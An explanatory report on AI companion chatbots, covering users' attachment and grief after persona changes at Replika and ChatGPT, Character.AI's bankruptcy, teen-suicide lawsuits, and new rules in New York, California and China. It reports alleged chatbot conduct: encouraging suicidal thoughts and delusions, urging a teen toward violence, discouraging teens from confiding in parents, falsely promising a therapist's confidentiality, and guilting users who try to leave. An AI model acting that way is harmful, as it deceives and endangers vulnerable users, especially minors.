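When a character stops behaving like itself, its user often tries to repair it. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to help analyse 22,374 discussions from Character.AI's Reddit forum. It describes users as both performers and directors, who play a part in the story and also shape the character's identity. The emotional effects users reported included attachment and embarrassment. The researchers collected the forum's top-ranking posts, so experiences that many readers found funny or familiar are probably overrepresented.

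ChatGPT users do similar work when a model update changes their companion. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026), which draws on 13 interviews, 43 survey responses and over 41,000 Reddit posts and comments, describes how they write instructions to steer it back to its earlier behaviour. Some also remind it of their shared history. One user in Poonsiriwong and colleagues' collection kept archives of conversations, letters and shared adventures and fed them back to the chatbot to restore the character.

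These efforts complicate the idea that consistency is what makes people dependent. An unreliable persona gave these users more work without making them less dependent. The work may strengthen the bond, since someone who has written up two years of shared history has a lot to lose by leaving. None of the studies tested this.

Teenagers describe similar problems. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, collected 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts by people whom a language model judged to be aged 13 to 17. Nobody verified their ages. Users describe finding comfort, exploring their identity and rehearsing relationships, but also companions that replaced friends and disrupted schoolwork. Some characters drifted into romantic or sexual roles that the user didn't want. Some users felt guilt or grief even though they knew the companion was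 artificial.

The search favoured posts about problems by giving extra points to those that combined attachment with distress. The instructions for choosing quotations also gave priority to dependence and difficulty stopping. The study therefore describes what can go wrong, but it can't show what a typical teenager experiences.

Namvarpour and colleagues think a relationship with a companion feels mutual for three reasons: it responds to what the user says, it seems to share a past with them, and it seems to be someone. This may explain why a companion's failure can hurt without ending the relationship. For example, if it forgets a girl's exam, it weakens her sense that they share a past, but it still answers when she writes at 2 a.m.

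### Replika in 2023 and ChatGPT in 2025

A company can change every user's companion on the same day. In February 2023, Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. Adult subscribers outside Italy also lost the feature, and some experienced this as a romantic rejection. Users described their companions as "cold", "hollow" and "lobotomized".

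Many people used GPT-4o as a companion in ChatGPT. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, which the company had advertised in advance. The new model was reportedly colder and less sycophantic.

De Freitas and colleagues compared 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each update. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, gives the results of their study, which *Nature Human Behaviour* published:

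| | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about losing an attachment that also mentioned mental health | about 20% | about 15% |

Posts expressing sadness and anger about a loss also became more common. The mentions of mental health included words such as "depressed", "suicide" and "can't cope", which do not amount to diagnoses.

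The percentages are shares of posts, not of people, so they can rise without more people becoming unhappy. If 20 of every 100 posts about ChatGPT were negative before the update, and the same unhappy people then posted twice as often, 40 of 120 posts, or 33%, would be negative. De Freitas also points out that people who post on Reddit are more likely to be heavy users. He suspects that both their personal circumstances and the design of the apps contribute to such strong reactions.

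Users' descriptions of the change are more revealing than the percentages. They wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else", so they were complaining more about a lost identity than a missing feature. The switch to GPT-5 was also a rough version of the replacement test for telling attachment from dependence. Some people still missed the original, but because GPT-5 was less warm, people who depended only on warmth would have complained too.

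Huiqian Lai (2026) of Syracuse University analysed 1,482 social media posts from #Keep4o, the campaign to bring back GPT-4o. Some users had built the model into their work, and others were attached to it as a unique companion. About 27% of the posts showed emotional attachment, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"*. Lai concludes that taking away people's choice of model was a key reason individual complaints turned into a collective protest.

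Some people who lost a companion missed being understood. Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o*, a small study of online communities, quotes a neurodivergent user who found it transformative to have a space that adapted to their brain, "not the other way around". Another user wrote that they had cried for a whole day.

The complaints led OpenAI to bring GPT-4o back temporarily and to try to make GPT-5 warmer. In February 2026, as GPT-4o's final retirement from ChatGPT approached, Fortune (2026) reported that some users were trying to build their own versions of it. They trained the copies using GPT-4o itself, which was still available to software developers.

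### "Trapped behind the Safety Layer"

People can react very differently to the same update. Poonsiriwong and colleagues, who work at the MIT Media Lab, wanted to know why, and read about 800 posts from five Reddit forums about changed, deleted or abandoned companions. (They write that a preliminary analysis found over 80,000 posts about such endings, but this is probably too high. The figure comes from a language model, which flagged 28% of the posts in the collection. When two of the researchers read a random 500, only 10% were about endings, which would make about 31,000.)

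Many users thought of their companion as separate from the company and the model it ran on. "We started on GPT, and now he's running in Kindroid," one wrote, referring to another companion app. When these users blame the company for a change, they may believe their companion still exists and needs rescuing. Some described their companion as "trapped behind the Safety Layer". They rewrote prompts, uploaded old chats and looked for ways around the new restrictions. One user with archives knew that the restored character would fail again, and wrote, "I'm addicted and I can't stop this cyclical sequence of pain."

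People who saw a loss as final were more likely to look back on the relationship and move on. Poonsiriwong and colleagues explain the difference with ambiguous loss, an idea from grief research. It is hard to mourn someone who is neither clearly present nor clearly gone, and an altered companion still answers to the same name. Even a companion's death wasn't always final, as one user reported having partly "reincarnated" a companion on Google's Gemini.

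Even when a companion app shuts down completely, people may disagree about what they have lost. When Soulmate closed in 2023, some users held digital funerals. Jaime Banks, who studied responses to the closure, found that users wavered between seeing it as the end of a product, a breakup and a death.

Users who ended the relationship themselves usually found it easier to move on, even when it hurt. One married man with children had spent more and more time playing a prince protected by a female knight, and he felt empty and broken after uninstalling the app. Another user credited their companion with helping them realise that they were transgender and giving them the confidence to come out. The user left because they no longer wanted to hide "in a digital space".

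This doesn't prove that choosing to leave makes the loss easier, because people may leave only once they feel ready. Those who recover also have less reason to keep posting on a forum about companions, so a study of posts will probably overcount people who haven't recovered.

### Character.AI under a new owner

Whether a companion survives can also depend on its company's finances. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 and sought to sell or license all or most of its assets, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It had already banned under-18s from open-ended chats after a teenage user's suicide and a resulting lawsuit. Several users described the ban as "absolute hell".

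In December, Character.ai named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which a New York investment firm backs, as the winning bidder for its website, apps, brand and AI models (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The winning bid was over $32 million. Disney won certain legal claims and a licence to some of the company's intellectual property for $20 million. The sale still needs the court's approval.

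The company plans to keep the service running, so users may keep their characters. But the new owner will control the models that generate them and could change them as abruptly as Replika did. None of these studies has yet followed Character.AI's users through the sale.

The chats are also for sale. Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that forty-two state attorneys general tried to block the deal and say the data include chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belong to minors. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, quotes a Character.AI chatbot that posed as a therapist during a test by two consumer groups and promised, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." Jones argues that the court should pause the sale of the data and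 models until it knows how the company built them.

Privacy and continuity conflict when a companion service changes owners, because a companion can't keep its shared past with a user unless the records move to the new owner. The company says it won't transfer the accounts and data of under-18s, which protects their privacy but erases whatever history they had with their characters.

### Notice, exports and endings

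Keeping a persona stable spares attached users a loss, but it also gives them longer to become attached to a companion that the company may later have to change. A developer has to change a companion that encourages self-harm, for example, even if its users love it as it is.

Ideally, a developer would fix the dangerous behaviour and keep the name, memories and manner. The two updates show how hard this is. When Replika removed one kind of conversation, some users felt that the whole character had become cold. GPT-5 was both less flattering and less warm, and in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a single adjustment to the model also changed both traits.

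Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models*, studied 150 Japanese and English posts about the switch to GPT-5 and suggests softening such changes with a gradual transition in which both models stay available. Users would keep some choice, which matters if Lai is right about why they protested. But the company would have to keep running a version it considers less safe, and the most attached users would probably be the last to leave it.

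Poonsiriwong and colleagues want companies to plan for endings from the start. They designed a companion in the form of a cloud, because people expect clouds to disappear. In their mock-ups, when a user has made progress, such as contacting a friend despite social anxiety, the app suggests ending the relationship with the companion and reviews what the user has learned. They also recommend advance notice, a gradual "sunset mode", readable copies of old chats and a review of the psychological effects before a major update, according to *What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?*, a summary on OpenAI's forum.

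Nobody has yet tested these designs with users, and some could backfire. Copies of old chats would let people keep their memories, but some users already use such archives to try repeatedly to revive a companion. If users learn that the companion may suggest parting when they share good news about a friend, they might stop sharing good news. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also accept that steering people towards human relationships can be paternalistic, especially when someone has no welcoming community.

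Explaining how a companion works has mixed effects. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) had 22 adults chat for a month with Day, a companion that followed conversational strategies they didn't know about. One participant said it had "a mind of its own". In interviews afterwards, the researchers revealed Day's strategies and what it had recorded about each person. This made some people feel more in control and left others disenchanted. Disenchantment might help someone who wants to stop using a companion, but it could also spoil a companionship that does no harm.

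Kirk and colleagues offered their participants a chance to say goodbye to their chatbot, which is the closest thing to experimental evidence on farewells. But the participants had been assigned a chatbot for a month, which is very different from choosing a partner and staying with it for years. The researchers also didn't randomly assign anyone to leave without a farewell.

It is also unclear how much advance notice helps. The share of negative posts rose by 13 percentage points after OpenAI's update, which was announced in advance, and by 25 after Replika's sudden one. But Replika is explicitly for intimate relationships and had removed a sexual feature, so the difference may have had little to do with notice. A company could test this by giving a randomly chosen half of its users a month's notice of its next update and comparing how the two groups feel in the weeks after the change.

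## Court cases, clinical reports and the rules that followed

Deaths and psychotic episodes are too rare to show up reliably in a trial or a survey of a thousand people, so most of what we know about them comes from lawsuits and clinical reports about individual people. A lawsuit begins as one side's account, so it matters whether a claim is still an allegation, has ended in a settlement or has become a court's finding.

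### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, had sexualised conversations with a Character.AI chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character before he died by suicide in 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that he had become deeply attached to the character and that it had encouraged his suicidal thoughts.

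The defendants asked the judge, Anne Conway, to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the constitutional right to free speech protects what a chatbot writes. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's account is true and decides only whether the law would then offer a remedy. In May 2025 Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let all the others go ahead, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. She wrote that she was "not prepared" to treat the chatbot's output as speech "at this stage", but she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive it, the Free Speech Center reports.

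*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, on the free-speech group FIRE's website, calls the judge's analysis of this question cursory. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, stresses her words "at this stage", which left her free to rule differently later.

In January 2026, Google and Character.AI settled Garcia's case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC17 News. In one of the lawsuits against Character.AI, a chatbot had allegedly told a 17-year-old that killing his parents was a reasonable response to limits on his screen time. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the settlement terms are secret and that the court filings contain no admission of liability. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case,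 according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

The lawsuit over Setzer's death was settled, so no court decided whether the chatbot contributed to it. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because a trial would be expensive and embarrassing even if it won.

### From one family to eight states

The best-known case against OpenAI concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California whose family says ChatGPT acted as his "suicide coach". OpenAI denies that the chatbot was responsible for his death. In another case, ChatGPT allegedly goaded a 23-year-old graduate student in Texas into ignoring family members before the student died by suicide. A third lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the delusions that led a Connecticut man to kill his mother and himself (Singer and Sheehan, 2026, *China Is Worried About AI Companions.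 Here's What It's Doing About Them*).

States then began to sue as well, starting with Florida on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) accuses OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of hiding serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. The state wants civil penalties and an order to stop the company from collecting certain data from children under 13 without their parents' consent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026).

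On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They argue that the company made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, then abused that trust when the chatbot reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan attacks. OpenAI already faced dozens of private lawsuits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Arizona also alleges ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from telling parents or friends what they have told it. OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them.

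The eight states are using consumer protection laws, which mainly concern whether a company treated its customers unfairly or misled them. A state can usually win such a case without proving that the product caused a particular death, so even a victory might not settle whether it did.

### What one patient can show

Doctors face the same question when a patient develops delusions after weeks of talking to a chatbot. A paper in *JMIR Mental Health*, by researchers at Northeastern University London and King's College London, draws on existing research about emotional relationships with companion chatbots and general assistants. It lists possible harms, including addiction-like attachment, worsening symptoms, harmful advice and suicidal acts, and possible benefits, including short-term relief from loneliness. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing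 to Billions*, describes the paper under a headline that chatbots "appear to be causing" serious harm. The passages she quotes are more cautious and describe outcomes that can be linked to heavy use.

Part of the difficulty is that some users would fall ill anyway. Suppose, with invented figures, that 3 in 10,000 people have a first psychotic episode each year and 100 million people use a chatbot. Then

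$$100{,}000{,}000 \times 0.0003 = 30{,}000$$

users would have one in a year even if chatbots had no effect at all. Many of them would have told the chatbot about their strange ideas, and some of those conversations would look terrible in a case report.

A detailed case report with dated chat records can still show whether the delusion came before the heavy use, and whether the chatbot questioned the delusion or added to it. The evidence that the chatbot was a cause would be stronger if the patient recovered after giving it up and relapsed after going back. But a patient in hospital also gets medication and sleep, either of which could explain the recovery. Mania can also keep someone awake and chatting all night, in which case the illness is causing the heavy use.

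These reports are better evidence that a chatbot made a crisis worse than that it started one. According to JURIST, Setzer had been struggling with his mental health, which makes it harder to say what caused his death. That doesn't excuse the chatbot's responses if they encouraged a suicidal boy.

### The features that plaintiffs blame

Many of the complaints concern the chatbot's persona. Some Character.AI characters present themselves as psychologists, therapists and doctors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), which describes a court filing by 40 attorneys general. A user who believes such a character may take its advice over a parent's or decide that she doesn't need a real doctor.

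In August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to a dozen AI companies about another complaint, chatbots' romantic exchanges with children. According to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025), internal documents show that Meta had authorised its assistants to "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay" with children as young as eight.

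In testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) also blamed chatbots' memory, which she said captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids". In her lawsuit, she alleges that a character kept up an exploitative relationship with her son while he was having suicidal thoughts. A chatbot in that position should drop the role and direct the user to help.

Developers work hard on memory and on keeping a chatbot in character, because both make it better company. The cases against OpenAI suggest that these features may not be mainly to blame for harm, since ChatGPT is a general assistant without a lover's persona. The eight states suing OpenAI object above all to ChatGPT's agreeableness and show of compassion. *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (People's Daily Online, 2026) reports their claim that OpenAI designed it to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and spend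 more time with it.

### Mina in New York

New York's S9051B, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, goes furthest in regulating personas. From 1 January 2027 it bars twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature for under-18s. Six of them would rule out most of what makes a companion a companion. The examples are illustrations and don't come from the law:

| Feature barred for minors | What it would probably rule out |
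|---|---|
| Suggesting that it is human, alive or has human emotions, even as a fictional character | "I'm Mina, I'm 24 and I live in Busan" |
| Implying a personal or professional relationship, or authority over the user | Playing an older sister or a therapist |
| Personal opinions or emotional appeals | XiaoIce's love of Ashin |
| Flattery or sycophancy | "Nobody writes as well as you" |
| Unprompted questions or remarks about the user's feelings | "You seem sad tonight" |
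| Using health or personal information from an earlier session, or from more than 12 hours ago | Asking how her sister's exam went |

The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) also bars sexual content and forbids chatbots to mislead minors about being machines, put engagement ahead of safety, or encourage self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse. Under the law, chatbots may not urge minors to keep secrets, isolate themselves or avoid professional help. The twelfth category lets the attorney general add other features that simulate companionship.

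It applies to almost any generative AI that holds a continuing conversation, so it covers ChatGPT as well as Character.AI. Customer-service bots and research tools are exempt only if they can't talk about anything else.

Adults can still use Mina, but the operator must first use an approved method to confirm that they are adults. Ticking a box that says "I am over 18" isn't enough. An adult who refuses every check will presumably get the version for minors.

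The memory rule could backfire. If a girl tells a chatbot on Monday that she has been thinking about suicide, an innocent-sounding question on Wednesday would worry anyone who knew about Monday. But the law has no exception allowing the chatbot to use the earlier conversation to keep her safe. The attorney general can write detailed regulations and could address the problem in them.

### California's defaults and audits

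California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, is much milder. According to the text in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025), an operator must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a procedure for referring suicidal users to crisis services. At least every three hours, it must remind users it knows are minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

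The head of Common Sense Media called California's chatbot law "basically a Nothing Burger", according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids*. The day he signed it, Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill because it was so broad that it might have kept children from using chatbots at all, the law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports.

He signed a second law, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. Its official name is Adam's Law, evidently after Adam Raine. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, it builds on a ballot proposal that Common Sense Media and OpenAI had abandoned. The text is in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

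Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from telling a child that it is human or has emotions, expressing romantic interest, claiming a special understanding of the child, praising the child excessively or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. The chatbot also must not discourage breaks or ask for purchases to keep the relationship going. Unlike New York's law, these rules don't obviously rule out a plainly non-human character with strong opinions.

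Default settings for children switch off memory and notifications and limit use to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change them. The memory rule is looser from the age of 16, and at any age it doesn't apply to information needed for the child's safety, so a Californian chatbot could take such information from an earlier conversation into account. An operator that decides a child is in imminent danger must alert a linked parent where that is safe or connect the child directly to a crisis line.

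Independent auditors have to check each operator by 2029 and every two years after that. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032, which could leave out many small companion apps. The full audit reports stay confidential, though operators must publish summaries.

SB 1119 seems to leave a six-month gap in the rules for minors. It deletes the earlier law's rules for minors, including the three-hour break reminder, and California laws normally take effect on 1 January. But most of the replacement rules start on 1 July 2027. Unless another law covers those six months, operators won't have to send minors any break reminders during that time.

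### China's rule against dependence

China's Interim Measures, in force since 15 July 2026, also protect adults. They apply to services that imitate a human personality to offer continuing emotional interaction, but not to customer service, work assistants or education. Providers may not cater to users excessively, induce emotional dependence or damage users' real relationships. Minors may not have virtual partners or virtual relatives, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent to use other services of this kind, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

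Some of the rules address problems that researchers have measured. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not obstruct them by continuing the conversation. This would outlaw replying to a goodbye with "I exist solely for you, remember?" Providers must, if they can, give notice before closing a service, but Latham & Watkins mention no duty to give notice before changing a chatbot's personality, the kind of change that upset Replika and ChatGPT users.

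Providers also have to detect dependence and extreme emotions. They must remind users who show signs of dependence that they are talking to AI, and give them a reminder for every two hours of continuous use. If someone's life is in danger, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. A draft from December 2025 had required a human employee to take over such conversations. Singer and Sheehan cite the scholar Jeremy Daum's objection that a stranger suddenly appearing in what seemed a private chat could make matters worse.

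They also expected regulators to soften the draft's ban on training models with users' conversations without consent. The final rules require separate consent only for sensitive personal information, but much of the useful material in a companion chatbot's records is sensitive.

The government encourages the use of companion chatbots for elderly people, according to the Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). Its approval depends on users not becoming too dependent on them.

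The three sets of rules compare like this:

| | New York S9051B | California SB 1119 | China's Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protects | Under-18s | Under-18s | Everyone, minors most |
| Covers | Almost any conversational AI | Chatbots that can meet social needs | Services for continuing emotional interaction |
| Memory | No personal details after 12 hours | Off by default, looser from 16 | Users can copy or delete their history |
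| Time | No limit | Two hours a day by default | Reminders, and limits for minors |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Public prosecutors and injured families | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies |
| Maximum fine | $25,000 per violation | $15,000 per child for each intentional violation | About $30,000 |

If a company negligently let a chatbot tell 10,000 Californian children that it loved them, the penalty could reach $50 million, at up to $5,000 per child. New York's maximum for the same number of children would be $250 million if each child counted as one violation, but the law doesn't define a violation. A Chinese fine would be far smaller, although regulators there can order a service to close and app stores can remove it.

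### Break reminders and crisis referrals

Companies had changed their products before most of these laws took effect. In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats with its characters and check users' ages. The attorneys general call the company's restrictions incomplete and point out that a future owner could reverse them. ChatGPT now has parental controls, break reminders and, since August 2026, a set of features called ChatGPT for Teens.

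The public evidence that such measures work is very thin. OpenAI says that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, but this doesn't show that the reminders shortened anyone's use. It also tells us little about heavy users. If 95 of 100 teenagers spent 5 minutes a day and the other five spent three hours, the average would be

$$\frac{95 \times 5 + 5 \times 180}{100} = 13.75 \text{ minutes.}$$

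Someone who talks to a companion for two hours every night would never see a reminder that appears after three hours. Reminders that a chatbot isn't human also give many attached users no new information.

Crisis referrals are easier to justify without testing them in a trial, because a phone number places no burden on the user and might save a life. From July 2027, SB 243 requires operators to report how many referrals they made in the previous year. That count could rise because more users were in danger or because the software got better at detecting them, and it won't show whether anyone called.

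New York's ban will let researchers compare teenagers there with those in some neighbouring states, who may keep their companions. The 12-hour rule should help if a chatbot's memory is what makes people dependent. Memory made little difference in Kirk and colleagues' trial, though the trial involved only adults and short daily chats.

### "Simulated companionship" and homework

The most common objection to New York's law is that it is unclear what it bans. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, warned that the law would effectively eliminate AI tutors that adapt to a pupil, creative writing, and tools that use emotion to motivate children with special needs. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* added coding assistants and accessibility software to this list. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, which studies technology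 policy, said in LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and banned behaviour begins.

Both business groups were writing about earlier versions of the bill, and the final exemptions only partly address their objections. A tutor that can discuss only algebra may be exempt, but a general assistant that helps with algebra isn't. The final law is broader in one way than the wording CCIA objected to, which covered flattery only when it took priority over the user's safety. Under the final law, "Great work, you've nearly got it!" could be a violation if someone decided it was flattery.

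CCIA also wanted the law to protect only children under 13, in line with federal privacy rules. That limit would have excluded Setzer, who was 14, and Raine, who was 16. Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill in the state assembly, cited Raine's death when he answered its opponents, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*.

Age checks create a privacy risk for everyone, including adults who confide in a companion because they can do so anonymously. New York requires operators to offer at least one method that doesn't involve an official identity document or that keeps the user anonymous. Operators must delete the information immediately after the check unless another law requires them to keep it. California relies first on an age bracket supplied by the user's device or app store, and lets operators avoid checks by giving every user the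 protections meant for children.

If a court decides that a chatbot's output is speech, or that teenagers have a right to receive it, companies may also challenge a ban on the chatbot's "personal opinions" as a violation of free speech. Garcia's case might have helped to answer these questions, but it ended before it could.

Some teenagers will also lose something they value. When Character.AI announced its ban, the families' lawyers worried about the psychological effect of suddenly cutting off young people who had come to depend on its characters. New York's law has no transition period for these users and takes effect about nine weeks after the signing, in the middle of the winter holidays. CCIA expects some minors to move to foreign or underground apps, which may have no crisis procedure. Companies could reduce that risk by telling young users in advance, letting them say goodbye and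 helping them find a person to talk to.
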